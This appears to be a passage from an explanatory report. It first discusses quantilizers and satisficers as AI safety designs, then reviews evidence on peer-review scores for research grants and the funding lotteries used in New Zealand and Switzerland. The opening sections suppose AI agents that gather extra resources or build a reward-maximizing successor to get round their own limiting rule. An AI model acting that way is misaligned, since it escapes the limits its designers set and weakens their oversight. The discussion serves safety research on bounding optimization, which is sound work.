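A satisficer's threshold doesn't determine which passing option it takes. In the three-answer example, answers A and C both pass a threshold of 0.6, so a satisficer could always take C and still follow its rule.

Satisficers can also end up behaving like maximizers. If the threshold applies to the outcome, a system that makes reaching it as likely as possible is maximizing a probability. A machine told to make at least one paperclip could always make another in case it had miscounted, or acquire more resources in case something went wrong. Setting the threshold close to the highest achievable score has a similar effect, because only extreme options will pass.

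Adding a random draw doesn't solve this if every passing option is equally likely. Suppose 1,000 plans would reach the threshold, and 950 of them begin by acquiring extra money or computing power because there are more ways to succeed with resources than without. An even draw picks one of those 950 plans 95% of the time. If people hardly ever act on such plans, a quantilizer with a human base distribution would seldom pick one either, because that distribution gives them little probability.

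A language model that regenerates its answers does have such a base distribution. Gans describes systems in which a second model estimates whether an answer is acceptable, and the system then shows the answer, refuses or generates another. Generating answers until one passes is the same as quantilizing with q equal to the share of answers that pass. No answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the limit is two if half of the answers pass and a thousand if one in a thousand does. A fixed threshold therefore gives the least protection on the prompts where acceptable answers are rarest. A developer can fix this by having the system give up after, say, ten attempts. The limit is then ten on every prompt, but the system refuses more often.

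Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have proposed a different remedy called aspiration-based design. Their agent aims for a target, such as an expected total between 90 and 110, and has no reason to exceed it. At each step it chooses among actions that keep the target within reach, then adjusts the target for the next step. Many courses of action usually meet such a target, so the designer can have the agent prefer those that have predictable results or change little in the world.

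This design addresses the complaint that a threshold doesn't determine which option the agent picks, and it removes the motive for making extra paperclips. But it provides no guarantee comparable to Taylor's bound. An agent can reach an expected total of 100 by taking a gamble with an equal chance of producing 0 or 200, unless one of the additional criteria discourages it. It can also reach the target by exploiting an error in the proxy. The design's safety therefore depends heavily on the additional criteria, which are also imperfect measures of what people want.

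### Where does a safe base distribution come from?

Demski and Garrabrant raise this objection to quantilizers, and it is probably the most serious one. The usual suggestion is to draw options from human behaviour, which would make many bad plans unlikely. MIRI's example is a plan to cut cancer rates by increasing deaths from some other disease, which people hardly ever attempt.

Learning a human distribution well enough is difficult because the actions that matter most for safety are rare. Records of human behaviour contain few of them, so a model trained on those records may overstate their probability many times over. The quantilizer's limit is relative to the model's probabilities, so it carries over these errors. However, if a model is accurate enough to predict with near certainty what a particular person would do next, almost all the base probability lies on that one action, and the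 quantilizer has little to select from.

One reply is that the designer doesn't have to trust any individual action. Demski and Garrabrant note that the designer only needs to know that the average error under the distribution is small. This is a much weaker requirement than having a correct proxy, and it may be realistic for everyday tasks. A language model trained only to predict human text is one candidate for such a distribution, though human text includes plenty of bad advice.

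Even a perfect human distribution limits what the system can achieve. With q = 0.001, a quantilizer scores about as well on the proxy as the best of a thousand human attempts. Finding a plan so good that people would come up with it once in a trillion attempts requires a q of around one in a trillion, and the bound then allows a trillion times the ordinary level of harm. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks where a moderate improvement on human performance is enough.

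### How should q be set?

According to Demski and Garrabrant, if the proxy overestimates true value by at most c on average under the base distribution, a quantilizer's average overestimate is at most c/q. A designer who can accept an average overestimate of r should therefore set q = c/r. However, nobody has measured the errors that c averages over, and a few rare, enormous ones can dominate the average.

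A calculation shows how sensitive the result is. Suppose proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and true value never exceeds the score but falls short of it by an average of c. The top fraction q has an average score of 100 − 50q, so the guaranteed true value is

100 − 50q − c/q.

With c = 0.5, the best setting is q = 0.1, which guarantees 90, compared with 49.5 for imitation. The guarantee falls to 49.5 at q = 0.01 and to about −400 at q = 0.001. If the designer sets q = 0.1 but has underestimated c, which is really 10, the guarantee is −5, while imitation would have guaranteed 40.

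These are worst cases, and actual results could be much better, but that makes q harder to set by experiment. Demski and Garrabrant warn that lowering q can seem to improve performance right up to a sudden failure, so a cautious designer would have to stop lowering it while the visible results were still improving.

### What happens over many choices?

The bound applies to a single choice. If a system quantilizes separately at each of T steps, each step can make an option up to 1/q times as likely, so a sequence of choices can become up to (1/q)<sup>T</sup> times as likely. With q = 0.1 and ten steps, that is a factor of ten billion, so a sequence that people would follow once in a trillion times could occur once in a hundred.

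The factor matters only when the harm comes from the combination of steps. If each step does its own harm and earlier steps don't affect later ones, total expected harm is still at most 1/q times the base level. A chatbot answering unrelated questions from different people roughly fits this case. An agent that buys equipment, then rents a laboratory, then orders chemicals does not, because the sequence may be alarming even if each step is ordinary. MIRI reports that Taylor's analysis found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

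Quantilizing once, over complete plans, restores the original bound but leaves much less room for selection. Quantilizing each step separately would require a q of about 0.977 to keep a hundred-step plan within ten times its base probability, so the system could discard only the worst 2.3% of options at each step. Choosing among whole plans makes better use of the same tenfold limit, but the system has to generate and score many complete plans before it acts, and it can't easily respond to surprises.

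If harm depends on which situations the system gets into and adds up over time, the designer can limit how much more often the system enters each situation than a person would. The original proof still works when visits to situations replace single choices, and the bound on harm no longer grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### Would a quantilizer build another quantilizer?

It isn't obvious how to train an agent to be a quantilizer. Picking at random from the best of many samples is easy, and so is training a model to imitate the top-scoring recordings, as Carey did. But a trained model may behave in ways that appear in none of the recordings, and the bound doesn't cover that behavior. In a discussion published by Forethought, a proponent of risk-averse AI systems, which value each further gain less than the last, says how to train quantilizers is an open problem. The proponent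 adds that, unlike a quantilizer, a risk-averse system can still be an ordinary expected-utility maximizer.

Demski and Garrabrant object that a quantilizer able to modify itself or create other systems has no special reason to preserve its own rule. A maximizer generally has reason to build a successor with the same goal, because that serves the goal. A quantilizer scores possible successors like any other options, and a successor that maximizes may well score highest.

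MIRI replies that handing the task to a maximizer would be very unlikely under the base distribution, so a quantilizer would seldom do it. This is convincing for a system that books travel or answers medical questions, since people doing those jobs don't build AI systems, but much less so for a system that does machine-learning research. Engineers routinely train reward-maximizing systems, so the base distribution would contain many such actions, and a quantilizer with a small q could choose one nearly every time.

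## Do small differences in peer-review scores predict research output?

Peer-review scores partly predict research output, even among the best proposals, but not well enough to choose reliably between two proposals with close scores. A score's predictive validity is how well it predicts the outcome it is meant to predict. Most of the evidence on the predictive validity of peer-review scores comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Two teams analysed the same NIH records and reached conclusions that seem to contradict each other.

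### Two readings of the same NIH grants

About 200 NIH committees review applications. An application's percentile score ranks it against the others the same committee reviewed. Lower is better, so an application at the 5th percentile did better than about 95% of the others. NIH mostly funds applications in this order until the money runs out.

Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* is an annotated reprint of Li and Agha (2015). Li and Agha followed 137,215 R01 grants, the main type of NIH project grant, that NIH funded from 1980 to 2008. For each grant, they counted the publications that acknowledged it within five years, the citations to those publications through 2013, and related patents. They estimated how much output falls when the peer-review score is one standard deviation (about ten percentile points) worse.

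| What the comparison holds constant | Fewer publications | Fewer citations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.6% | 18.6% |
| Committee, year and NIH institute | 8.8% | 19.6% |
| Also the applicant's publication record | 7.4% | 15.2% |
| Also degrees, experience, past grants, institution, gender and ethnicity | 7.3% | 14.8% |

Scores might predict output only because committees reward applicants with strong publication records, who would publish more anyway. Controlling for those records reduced the difference in output, but most of it remained, so reviewers apparently learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from a CV.

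The link was stronger for the most influential work. With all the controls, a score ten points worse went with 22% fewer publications among the 0.1% most cited in their year. The link was also steepest among the best scores. Li and Agha predict that a grant near the 0th percentile will produce 0.05 more of these publications than one near the 10th, which is about as many as the average grant produces. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the predicted difference is only 0.0004.

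Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that many of these grants had scores too poor to win funding today. NIH's funding cutoff is seldom beyond the 20th percentile, and at some institutes it had been near the 10th. They therefore kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, about three quarters of the sample. They used Li and Agha's publication and citation counts but not their controls.

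Each extra percentile point went with 0.13 fewer publications and 9.6 fewer citations. But the score accounted for less than 1% of the variation in output between grants. Fang and colleagues also measured how often a grant picked at random from the more-cited half had a better score than one picked at random from the less-cited half. This measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0.5 for a coin toss. It was 0.54 for the NIH scores. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

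### How can both be right?

The two papers' estimates of the average effect differ less than their conclusions do. A slope of 9.6 citations per percentile point is about 3% of the full-sample average of 291 citations per grant, while Li and Agha's estimate without controls was 2% per point. The average decline was therefore, if anything, steeper in the paper that calls the scores poorly predictive.

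The conclusions differ because grants with the same score vary widely in output. On Fang and colleagues' slope, a grant at the 5th percentile should collect 96 more citations on average than one at the 15th. But their figures imply that citation counts have a standard deviation of about 600, so other differences between two grants can easily outweigh that gap. Even if a funder compared a hundred grants at each score, the expected gap would be barely larger than its standard error. With a thousand at each score, it would be about three and a half times the standard error, and the funder would almost certainly detect it. The gap can therefore matter to an agency that funds thousands of grants, even though it means very little to one applicant.

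Fang and colleagues noted a possible flaw in the evidence for the average effect. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while NIH came to require better scores for funding. Newer grants would therefore tend to have both better scores and more citations, regardless of the reviewers' skill. This probably isn't the main explanation, because the citation gap didn't shrink when Li and Agha compared only grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year.

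Fang and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that peer review can't discriminate between the 3rd and 20th percentiles. Grants at the 2nd percentile or better had significantly more citations than grants with worse scores, and beyond that point no percentile group differed significantly from its neighbours. However, many one-point declines that are each too small to detect can add up to a substantial one. In Li and Agha's smoothed curves, expected output keeps falling up to about the 50th percentile. A 2025 review, *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, reports essentially no signal between the 2nd and 20th percentiles and cites the AUC of 0.54, but that figure is for the whole range from 0 to 20.

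### Better scores, bigger budgets

Some of the extra output from better-scored grants could come from extra money. *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015) examined 6,873 new heart and blood-vessel grants that one NIH institute funded between 1980 and 2011, and counted their articles in the top 10% by citations for their topic, type and year. Grants with better scores produced modestly more of these articles, but the AUC was only 0.52. These grants also had larger budgets, and the number of top articles per million dollars was not associated with the score.

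That last result weakens the case that the extra output reflects reviewers' judgement alone, and Li and Agha's main comparisons did not adjust for grant size. But it doesn't prove that reviewers had merely sent more money to equally promising projects. If each extra dollar yields less than the one before, a large grant will produce fewer top articles per dollar than a small grant of equal promise, so dividing by the budget could hide a real difference in promise.

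Money seems to have mattered less in another US biomedical programme. In *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014) studied 227 grants chosen from 2,063 applications. They found no relationship between grant size and citations, but grants with better scores received more citations. When they averaged the citations of grants with the same score, the score explained 44% of the variation in those averages. This is far more than at NIH, but averaging removes most of the scatter between individual grants, which was large, as 30% of the grants produced 89% of the citations.

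### What winning grants can't show

These studies include only proposals that won funding, and a correlation usually weakens when researchers can see only the high-scoring cases, an effect called range restriction. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, looked at 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008 and found that 97% of the successful ones were at the 30th percentile or better. They compare this to a test for trainee pilots, where the correlation between test scores and completing the training was 0.64 among all applicants but only 0.18 among the 13% who scored best.

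If scores and outcomes are normally distributed, the expected weakening is

correlation among those selected = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²),

where r is the correlation among all applicants and u is the spread of scores among those selected divided by the spread among all applicants. For the best 13%, u is about 0.43, so a correlation of 0.64 should fall to about 0.34. The drop in the pilot example was therefore unusually severe.

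Fang and colleagues' result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 among grants in the top 20%, where u is about 0.47. Applying the formula in reverse gives a correlation of roughly 0.19 across all applications. This correction is rough because citation counts are far from normally distributed, but it suggests that review scores wouldn't strongly predict citations even without range restriction.

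Range restriction is a good reason not to judge peer review as a whole by how well its scores predict output among funded proposals. It is a weaker objection to the information claim, which concerns only the proposals near the top.

The funded applications with poor scores aren't typical of applications with those scores either. Lindner and Nakamura found that NIH chose about 15% of its grants out of order. Its staff look for applications that stand out from others with similar scores, and they may negotiate changes that fix weaknesses before the project starts. Both practices make the funded projects with poor scores better than is typical for those scores, so the scores look less predictive than they are. But NIH also cuts budgets and durations more for poorly scored projects, which could make the scores look more predictive. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

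These studies also don't observe what rejected projects would have achieved. Li and Agha think it unlikely that NIH systematically rejects high-potential work, because among funded projects, those with better scores tend to have better results. This is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that the same pattern holds for rejected proposals.

Citations are themselves a proxy for good research. Lindner and Nakamura argue that scientists often cite a paper because it helps them persuade readers, and that striking positive results attract more citations than equally relevant studies with small or null effects. Studies that compare review scores with citations underestimate reviewers' skill if reviewers favour careful work that gets few citations, and overestimate it if reviewers and citing authors follow the same fashions. So a weak correlation with citations can't establish that reviewers fail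 to recognise good research.

### A study that followed the losers

New Zealand's Marsden Fund, which pays for basic research, kept records on successful and unsuccessful applicants. It receives about 1,000 proposals a year and funds about 100. Panels first read one-page outlines and reject 71–84% of them. The remaining applicants submit full proposals, which outside referees score and the panels rank.

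Gush, Jaffe and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output*, followed the teams behind 1,263 full proposals from 2003 to 2008, 41% of which won funding. They counted everything the team members published, whether or not it came from the proposed project. Their model separates the effect of receiving the money from any tendency of the panel to pick better teams, and controls for each team's earlier output, field and year.

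Funding was associated with higher output, but a better rank was not. Among teams with the same earlier output and funding status, the lowest-ranked team was expected to produce 20–30% more than the highest-ranked one. This difference disappeared when earlier output was left out of the model, so Gush and colleagues suggest that panels may have given past performance too much weight. The outside referees' scores didn't predict citations either. Panels also couldn't identify unusually strong or weak teams, since neither the top tenth nor the bottom fifth of the rankings differed significantly from the rest.

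A lack of data doesn't seem to explain this. In the main citation model, the 95% confidence interval rules out any advantage for higher-ranked teams. In a model of publication counts, the interval includes zero and allows the highest-ranked team an advantage of at most about 3%. The journal version, *The effect of public funding on research output* (2018), revised some of the funding estimates but again found no systematic evidence that the panels' rankings predicted success.

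A team's total output is an imprecise measure of one proposal, though, because even an excellent project might be a small part of what several researchers publish over the following years. The effects of rank and funding are also hard to separate, because panels mostly fund the highest-ranked proposals. When Gush and colleagues analysed the funded and unfunded teams separately, higher-ranked teams still did slightly worse in both groups, but the result was statistically significant only among the unfunded.

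Marsden's results may differ from NIH's partly because its reviewers were less specialised. A single Marsden panel covers physical sciences and engineering, while NIH divides biomedicine among some 200 committees. A former Marsden panellist, writing for the New Zealand research centre Te Pūnaha Matatini, recalled that almost all the full proposals seemed fundable and that choosing among them seldom felt meaningful. This is to be expected, since the first stage had already removed about three quarters of the applications.

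### Would other reviewers have agreed?

Funders can also test their scores without waiting for research results by having other reviewers assess the same applications. This measures how reliable the scores are, which determines how far funders should shrink a noisy score towards the average.

In 1981, Cole, Cole and Simon reported an experiment with 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), half of them funded. A second set of reviewers scored the proposals, with about four reviewers per proposal in each set. For 25% of the proposals, the second set of scores would have reversed the funding decision. Cole and colleagues concluded that a proposal's fate depends roughly half on the merits of the proposal and applicant, and half on the luck of who reviews it.

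Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, thought the emphasis on "reversals" was overdramatic and argued that they added nothing to the correlations between the two sets of average scores, which were 0.60 to 0.66. A reversal was any proposal in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. Harnad was right, because if scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.63 should put about 28% of proposals in different halves, compared with 50% by chance. He also pointed out that using more reviewers would have raised the correlations, and that reviewers can disagree for good reasons.

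Graves and co-authors (2011) examined 2,705 proposals to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. They analysed how much scores varied within its 45 panels of seven to 13 members. According to Lab Online's *Winning research funding roulette can come down to chance*, they found that chance played a part in many funding decisions. Graves said that applicants often needed both a really good proposal and luck.

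The most pessimistic result comes from Pier and co-authors (2018), who had reviewers score 25 applications that NIH had already funded. The 83 ratings showed no agreement beyond chance. The estimated reliability of one reviewer's score was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, warn against generalizing this result to all peer review. Funded applications vary little in quality, so reliability among them will be low even if reviewers are careful. Among 2,076 NIH applications across the full range of quality, they estimated a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer's score and 0.61 for the average of three.

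*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest recent evidence, from 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. Its estimates are somewhat lower than those for NIH.

| Applications | One reviewer | Average of several reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| NSF, half of them funded | about 0.30 (implied by the average) | 0.60–0.66 (about four) |
| NIH, all standards | 0.34 | 0.61 (three) |
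| Four Norwegian funders | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 (three to five) |
| NIH, funded only | 0 (interval 0–0.14) | 0 |

The Norwegian funders would need eight to 14 reviewers per application to reach a reliability of 0.75, which researchers often treat as good. Better training might not help much. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that removing every reviewer's general strictness or leniency would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications. Subject experts disagreed with each other more than other reviewers did, perhaps because they notice more points on which informed people differ.

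High agreement can also coexist with low reliability, so reviewers who agree to within a few points can still leave the order at the funding line uncertain. The Norwegian funder whose reviewers gave the closest scores, the Foundation Dam, also had the lowest reliability, because its applications differed so little in score. Something similar may happen in the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie research grants. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement among reviewers and suggested that uniformly strong proposals might partly explain it. In a recent fellowship round with about 17,000 applicants and 1,610 awards, applications scoring as high as 97 out of 100 were not funded, according to Science|Business' *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded*.

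### Is there any agreement left near the top?

Erosheva and colleagues also estimated reliability among only the best NIH applications. It was almost exactly zero whenever they kept less than about 74% of the sample. Taken at face value, this would mean that reviewers' scores give no information about the order of the top three quarters.

That overstates the problem, because Erosheva and colleagues selected the top applications using the same ratings whose agreement they then measured. Keeping only applications with high average ratings makes those averages more alike, but it doesn't make the reviewers of any one application agree more. The estimated agreement can therefore be zero even when the applications differ in quality.

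A calculation gives a better idea of what fresh reviewers would find. It assumes normal distributions and the full-range NIH figures, with three reviewers picking the best fifth of applications. Because they sometimes pick the wrong ones, that fifth still contains about half of the original variance in quality, and a new reviewer's scores within it would have a reliability of about 0.21. With perfect selection, the reliability would be about 0.10. Pier and co-authors' interval includes 0.10 but not 0.21, so their results are compatible with weak agreement as well as with none.

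Low reliability limits how well a score can predict anything. If reviewers' errors are unrelated to the later outcome, then

correlation of score with outcome = √reliability × correlation of true quality with outcome.

The second correlation can't exceed one, so a score's correlation with any outcome can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.61, that limit is 0.78. Among the best fifth, if we take the lower figure of 0.10 for one reviewer's reliability, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.25 and the limit is 0.5.

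The observed correlation of 0.09 with citations is far below that ceiling, so noisy reviewing can't be the whole explanation. If the reliability is 0.25, even an unlimited number of reviewers would raise the correlation only to about 0.18. The rest of the gap comes from how unpredictable research is, quirks in citation counts, and qualities that reviewers value but citations don't reflect. A high ceiling doesn't guarantee good predictions, because reviewers who share a prejudice can agree and still be wrong.

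### How wide is the uncertain band?

The NIH reliability of 0.61 gives a rough estimate of the chance that the higher-ranked of two applications is truly better. The calculation below assumes that scores and errors are normally distributed, and that "truly better" means better in the average opinion of an unlimited number of reviewers.

| Percentiles compared | Chance that the higher-ranked one is truly better |
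|---|---|
| 9th and 11th | 54% |
| 10th and 20th | 65% |
| 10th and 30th | 75% |
| 10th and 50th | 87% |
| 10th and 80th | 97% |

Two points either side of a funding line at the 10th percentile are therefore almost meaningless. Ten points are somewhat informative, but the funder would still be wrong about one time in three. The funder is even less likely to pick the proposal that will produce more citations (AUCs of 0.52 and 0.54).

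Differences of a few percentile points in peer-review scores predict little about research output. Across the wider range from the 3rd to the 20th percentile at NIH, average output probably still declines as scores get worse. Small differences also seem to predict output at the very top, where the first two or three percentiles stand out. The Marsden results suggest that at some funders the uncertain band could include every proposal that survives the first stage, so a funder can't assume its band is as wide as another agency's.

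Coarse distinctions still carry information, at least about what other reviewers would think. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable for 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of this gap comes from the scale, which counted 1.0 to 1.9 as fundable and 2.0 to 5.0 as unfundable, so two reviewers could differ by two points on a weak application and both still reject it. But a funder that only wants to screen out weak applications needs no finer agreement than that. It is much harder to establish whether those applications would have produced less research, because few of them are funded, and even the Marsden study includes only applications that passed the panels' first cut.

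## What has New Zealand's funding lottery shown?

A government funder in New Zealand has awarded grants by lottery for more than a decade, and most applicants who answered a survey accept the method. The lottery hasn't shown whether a draw picks better or worse projects than a ranking would, partly because nobody ranks the applications.

The Health Research Council, the government's main funder of health research, introduced a lottery in 2013 for its Explorer Grants. It was the first major government funder to use one, according to *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020). The grants pay for early work on ideas that could transform a field, and make up about 2% of the Council's annual spending. Such ideas usually have little data behind them, so the Council thought it might be difficult or even inappropriate to score them against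 each other. It therefore applied the information claim to the whole scheme, not just to a band of close scores.

### The 2026 procedure

The Health Research Council's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025) describe these steps:

1. Staff check that the application has the support of a host organisation, such as a university, and follows the required format. They withdraw applications that don't, along with any on topics the Council has ruled out.
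2. Three members of an assessing committee read the application without knowing who wrote it. Each decides whether the idea is potentially transformative, whether the project is viable, and whether it is likely to advance Māori health. They don't score or rank it.
3. If a majority agree that it meets all three criteria, the application is fundable. Otherwise it is out.
4. The Council puts the fundable applications in random order and offers grants from the top of the list until the money runs out. Each grant is worth up to NZ$150,000 over as long as two years.
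5. The Council's governing body gives final approval.

To be transformative, an idea must have the potential to overturn existing theories or open up a new field. An obvious next step in existing research doesn't qualify, however good it is. Preliminary evidence isn't essential, and the assessors don't need to be specialists in the topic.

Applicants may not name themselves, their colleagues or their institution. This is hard to enforce in a small country. In earlier rounds, assessors who thought they recognised an applicant had to hand the application to someone else.

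The main change in 2026 was to the voting rule. In the years just before, an application went straight into the draw only if all three assessors approved it. The committee discussed some of the others at an online meeting, where a majority could add them to the pool. The Council has now dropped the meeting, and an application enters the draw if a majority of its three assessors approve it. This resembles the rule Liu and colleagues describe for 2013 to 2019, when two votes out of three were enough.

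The new rule saves the committee's time, but an application that two assessors reject is no longer reconsidered. The rule also makes it much easier for an application to enter the draw without discussion. If each assessor independently had a 50% chance of approving an application, it would have a 12.5% chance of getting all three votes but a 50% chance of getting at least two.

The Council also now lets winners spend the grant on salaries and overheads, and limits each lead researcher to one application. It has excluded some kinds of research, including work that looks only at biological mechanisms without showing how this could improve health. Under the 2026 guidelines, the governing body considers government priorities and the balance of its portfolio when it makes the final decision. If it used that discretion to pass over applications near the top of the random list, fundable applications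 would no longer have the equal chances promised in the same guidelines.

### How much does the draw decide?

In the first seven rounds, the assessors decided far more than the draw did. The counts below come from Liu and colleagues, and the last column is the share of fundable applications that won.

| Year | Applications | Declined by assessors | Fundable but lost the draw | Funded | Chance in the draw |
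|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 116 | 99 | 14 | 3 | 18% |
| 2014 | 24 | 18 | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| 2015 | 45 | 38 | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| 2016 | 38 | 29 | 0 | 9 | 100% |
| 2017 | 34 | 21 | 2 | 11 | 85% |
| 2018 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 2019 | 77 | 53 | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Total | 394 | 308 | 30 | 56 | 65% |

Of the 338 applications that failed, assessors turned down 91%. In 2016 and 2018 the draw had no effect, because every fundable application received money. Almost half of the applications that lost the draw were from the first round.

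The quality of the winners depended mainly on whether the assessors put the right applications in the pool. Their yes-or-no vote also draws an arbitrary line between applications with two yes votes and those with one.

A draw gives up less quality when a larger share of the pool gets funded. Suppose the assessors had ranked the fundable applications by average score, and those averages had a reliability of 0.25, roughly what the NIH data suggest for three reviewers judging strong applications. If scores were normally distributed, funding the top three of 17 in 2013 would have raised the winners' average quality by about 0.7 standard deviations compared with a draw, where quality means the average opinion of a very large number of reviewers. Funding the top 15 of 24 in 2019 would have raised it by only about 0.3. The real differences were probably smaller, since untested ideas should be harder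 to rank than ordinary proposals.

### What do applicants think of it?

The Council surveyed its applicants in September 2018 and January 2019. Liu and colleagues report that 126 (39%) of the 325 people invited replied. Of those, 63% thought random selection was acceptable for Explorer Grants, 25% did not and 12% were unsure. Fewer supported using it for other grants, with 40% in favour and 37% against.

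Winners liked the draw more than losers did. Among applicants from 2013 to 2018, who knew their results, the answers were:

| Result | Replied to the survey | Accept a draw for Explorer Grants | Accept a draw for other grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won funding | 23 of 38 (61%) | 18 (78%) | 13 (57%) |
| Fundable but lost the draw | 5 of 14 (36%) | 3 (60%) | 0 |
| Declined by assessors | 48 of 199 (24%) | 21 (44%) | 12 (25%) |

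Most of the applicants who liked the draw least had never been in it, because three assessors had already turned them down. They would probably have been unhappy with a ranking too. The views of applicants who lost the draw itself would be more useful, but only five of them replied.

The overall figure of 63% combines two groups of applicants. Among the 2013–2018 applicants, 55% of those who replied accepted the draw. Winners were much more likely to reply than unsuccessful applicants, and weighting each of these groups by the number of people invited lowers support to about 50%. Among the 2019 applicants, who didn't yet know their results, 74% of those who replied accepted it. Their response rate was also much higher (68%), so their answers are probably the best guide to what applicants think before the outcome affects their opinion. But everyone surveyed had chosen to apply to a scheme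 that uses a lottery, and researchers who strongly object to lotteries may not have applied.

Many respondents accepted a draw only if the applications in it were about equally good. Ten of them suggested that other schemes fund outstanding applications directly and draw lots among the rest.

The survey also casts doubt on one of the usual arguments for lotteries, that applicants will waste less time polishing their applications. Three quarters said the draw made no difference to how long they spent, 16% said they spent less time and 5% said they spent more. They typically spent about ten days on a six-page application. Liu and colleagues think the draw probably saved little time because applicants still had to persuade the assessors before they could enter it. A lottery with little or no review beforehand might save applicants more time, but it would let in more weak proposals. The survey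 didn't cover assessors, who may well have saved time by not having to rank applications.

### Did winning the draw lead to more research?

Explorer winners and losers in the same round had all passed the same test, and only chance decided who was funded. Researchers can therefore compare the two groups directly, without the kind of statistical model that the Marsden Fund study relied on.

Barnett and co-authors (2024) used the lottery to run what Oxford's Health Economics Research Centre describes as the first randomized experiment on how medical research funding affects academic productivity. They followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers, and their citation rate was 1.06 times as high. The 95% credible intervals, which contain the true ratio with 95% probability under the study's model, were 0.67 to 1.39 for publications and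 0.79 to 1.43 for citations.

These results are compatible with the grant cutting a researcher's publications by a third, raising them by more than a third, or having no effect. Philip Clarke, one of the study's researchers, called the results inconclusive and described the work as a proof of concept.

By a rough estimate from the width of the interval for publications, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the grant raised publications by nearly 70%. That is a lot to expect from NZ$150,000, especially if the researcher has other projects. Detecting a 10% increase with the same reliability would take about thirty times as many researchers, or around 2,600. The Explorer scheme produced only 86 fundable applications in its first seven rounds, so it can't reach that number in any reasonable time. Clarke and colleagues are now working with the British Academy, which also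 uses a lottery for its small grants.

The study compares researchers who got money with similar researchers who didn't, so it measures the effect of funding. Even a precise result would not have shown whether a lottery chooses better or worse than a ranking. A large benefit would be a reason to fund more researchers, but it wouldn't help the Council choose them.

The study bears only indirectly on choosing winners at random. If a grant made no difference to anyone's output, the choice of winners couldn't affect total output, so a draw wouldn't reduce it. But the study is far too small to establish that grants make no difference. Even if the average effect were near zero, some researchers could benefit greatly, and a good ranking might have identified them.

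To compare the two methods, the Council could ask its assessors to rank the fundable applications, draw the winners as usual without using the rankings, and later check whether higher-ranked winners did better. If they did, the draw is giving up some quality. If rank made no difference, that would support the information claim, and if the top-ranked winners did worse than those just below them, that would support the protection claim. This test would avoid a problem with the NIH data, where staff hand-picked some of the projects with poor scores. But with about 15 winners a year, it would take a long time to detect anything except a very large difference.

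Publications and citations are also doubtful measures of success for this scheme. The Council wants a few ideas that change a field and expects many of the others to fail. One such success could justify the whole programme while barely changing the average number of papers, and four years may be too soon to recognise it.

### Will the draw survive?

The government plans to abolish the Council, so the draw's future is uncertain, but the 2026 round went ahead. Seven University of Auckland projects won grants, including one on whether certain immune cells drive endometriosis, according to the university's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas*. The University of Otago won eight grants worth a total of NZ$1.2 million.

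On 12 November 2025, a Cabinet committee agreed to abolish the Council and give its funding role to a new national board, Research Funding New Zealand. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) will administer the money. Ministers argue in MBIE's *Transitioning health research funding from the Health Research Council* (2026) that a single board will simplify the system and make it easier to direct money towards national priorities, and that the Council would have too little left to do without its funding role. These reasons would apply whether or not the Council used a lottery.

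The Council will keep allocating health research money until the handover in 2028, and the government still has to pass a law to abolish it, so the Council could in principle hold another Explorer draw. But the 2026 round opened on 20 November 2025, and by 2 December 2026 the Council's *Ideas funding* page listed no round for 2027. The Council has continued other schemes, including its *2027 Projects* competition for grants of up to NZ$1.2 million or more, in which it ranks applicants and has brought back external peer review after a one-year pause.

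A missing round might only be late. On 15 October 2026, the government published new five-year investment plans that all public research funding is expected to follow. The Health Research Council was still working out how to fit its current and future rounds to them, according to its *Government releases Pillar Investment Plans to guide science investment* (2026). From July 2028, the annual budget for health research grants will also fall by about NZ$11.5 million, or 10%, according to the Council's *Changes to HRC funding to support new institute*.

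A draw can work alongside government priorities if the funder uses them to decide which applications may enter, as the Council did in 2026. It fits less well if ministers want the funder to favour some eligible projects over others. Research Funding New Zealand will use assessors, panels and experts to inform its decisions, according to MBIE's *Research Funding New Zealand* (2026). That process would allow a lottery after the review stage but doesn't require the new board to hold one.

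## How does Switzerland decide which proposals go into a draw?

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), the country's main public funder of research, puts a proposal into a draw when the panel's votes don't clearly place it above or below the funding line. It funds the proposals clearly above the line and rejects those clearly below it. Unlike New Zealand's Explorer scheme, which enters every approved application in its draw, SNSF uses a statistical model of the votes to decide how many proposals to enter, and sometimes it enters none.

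### Capsules in a bowl

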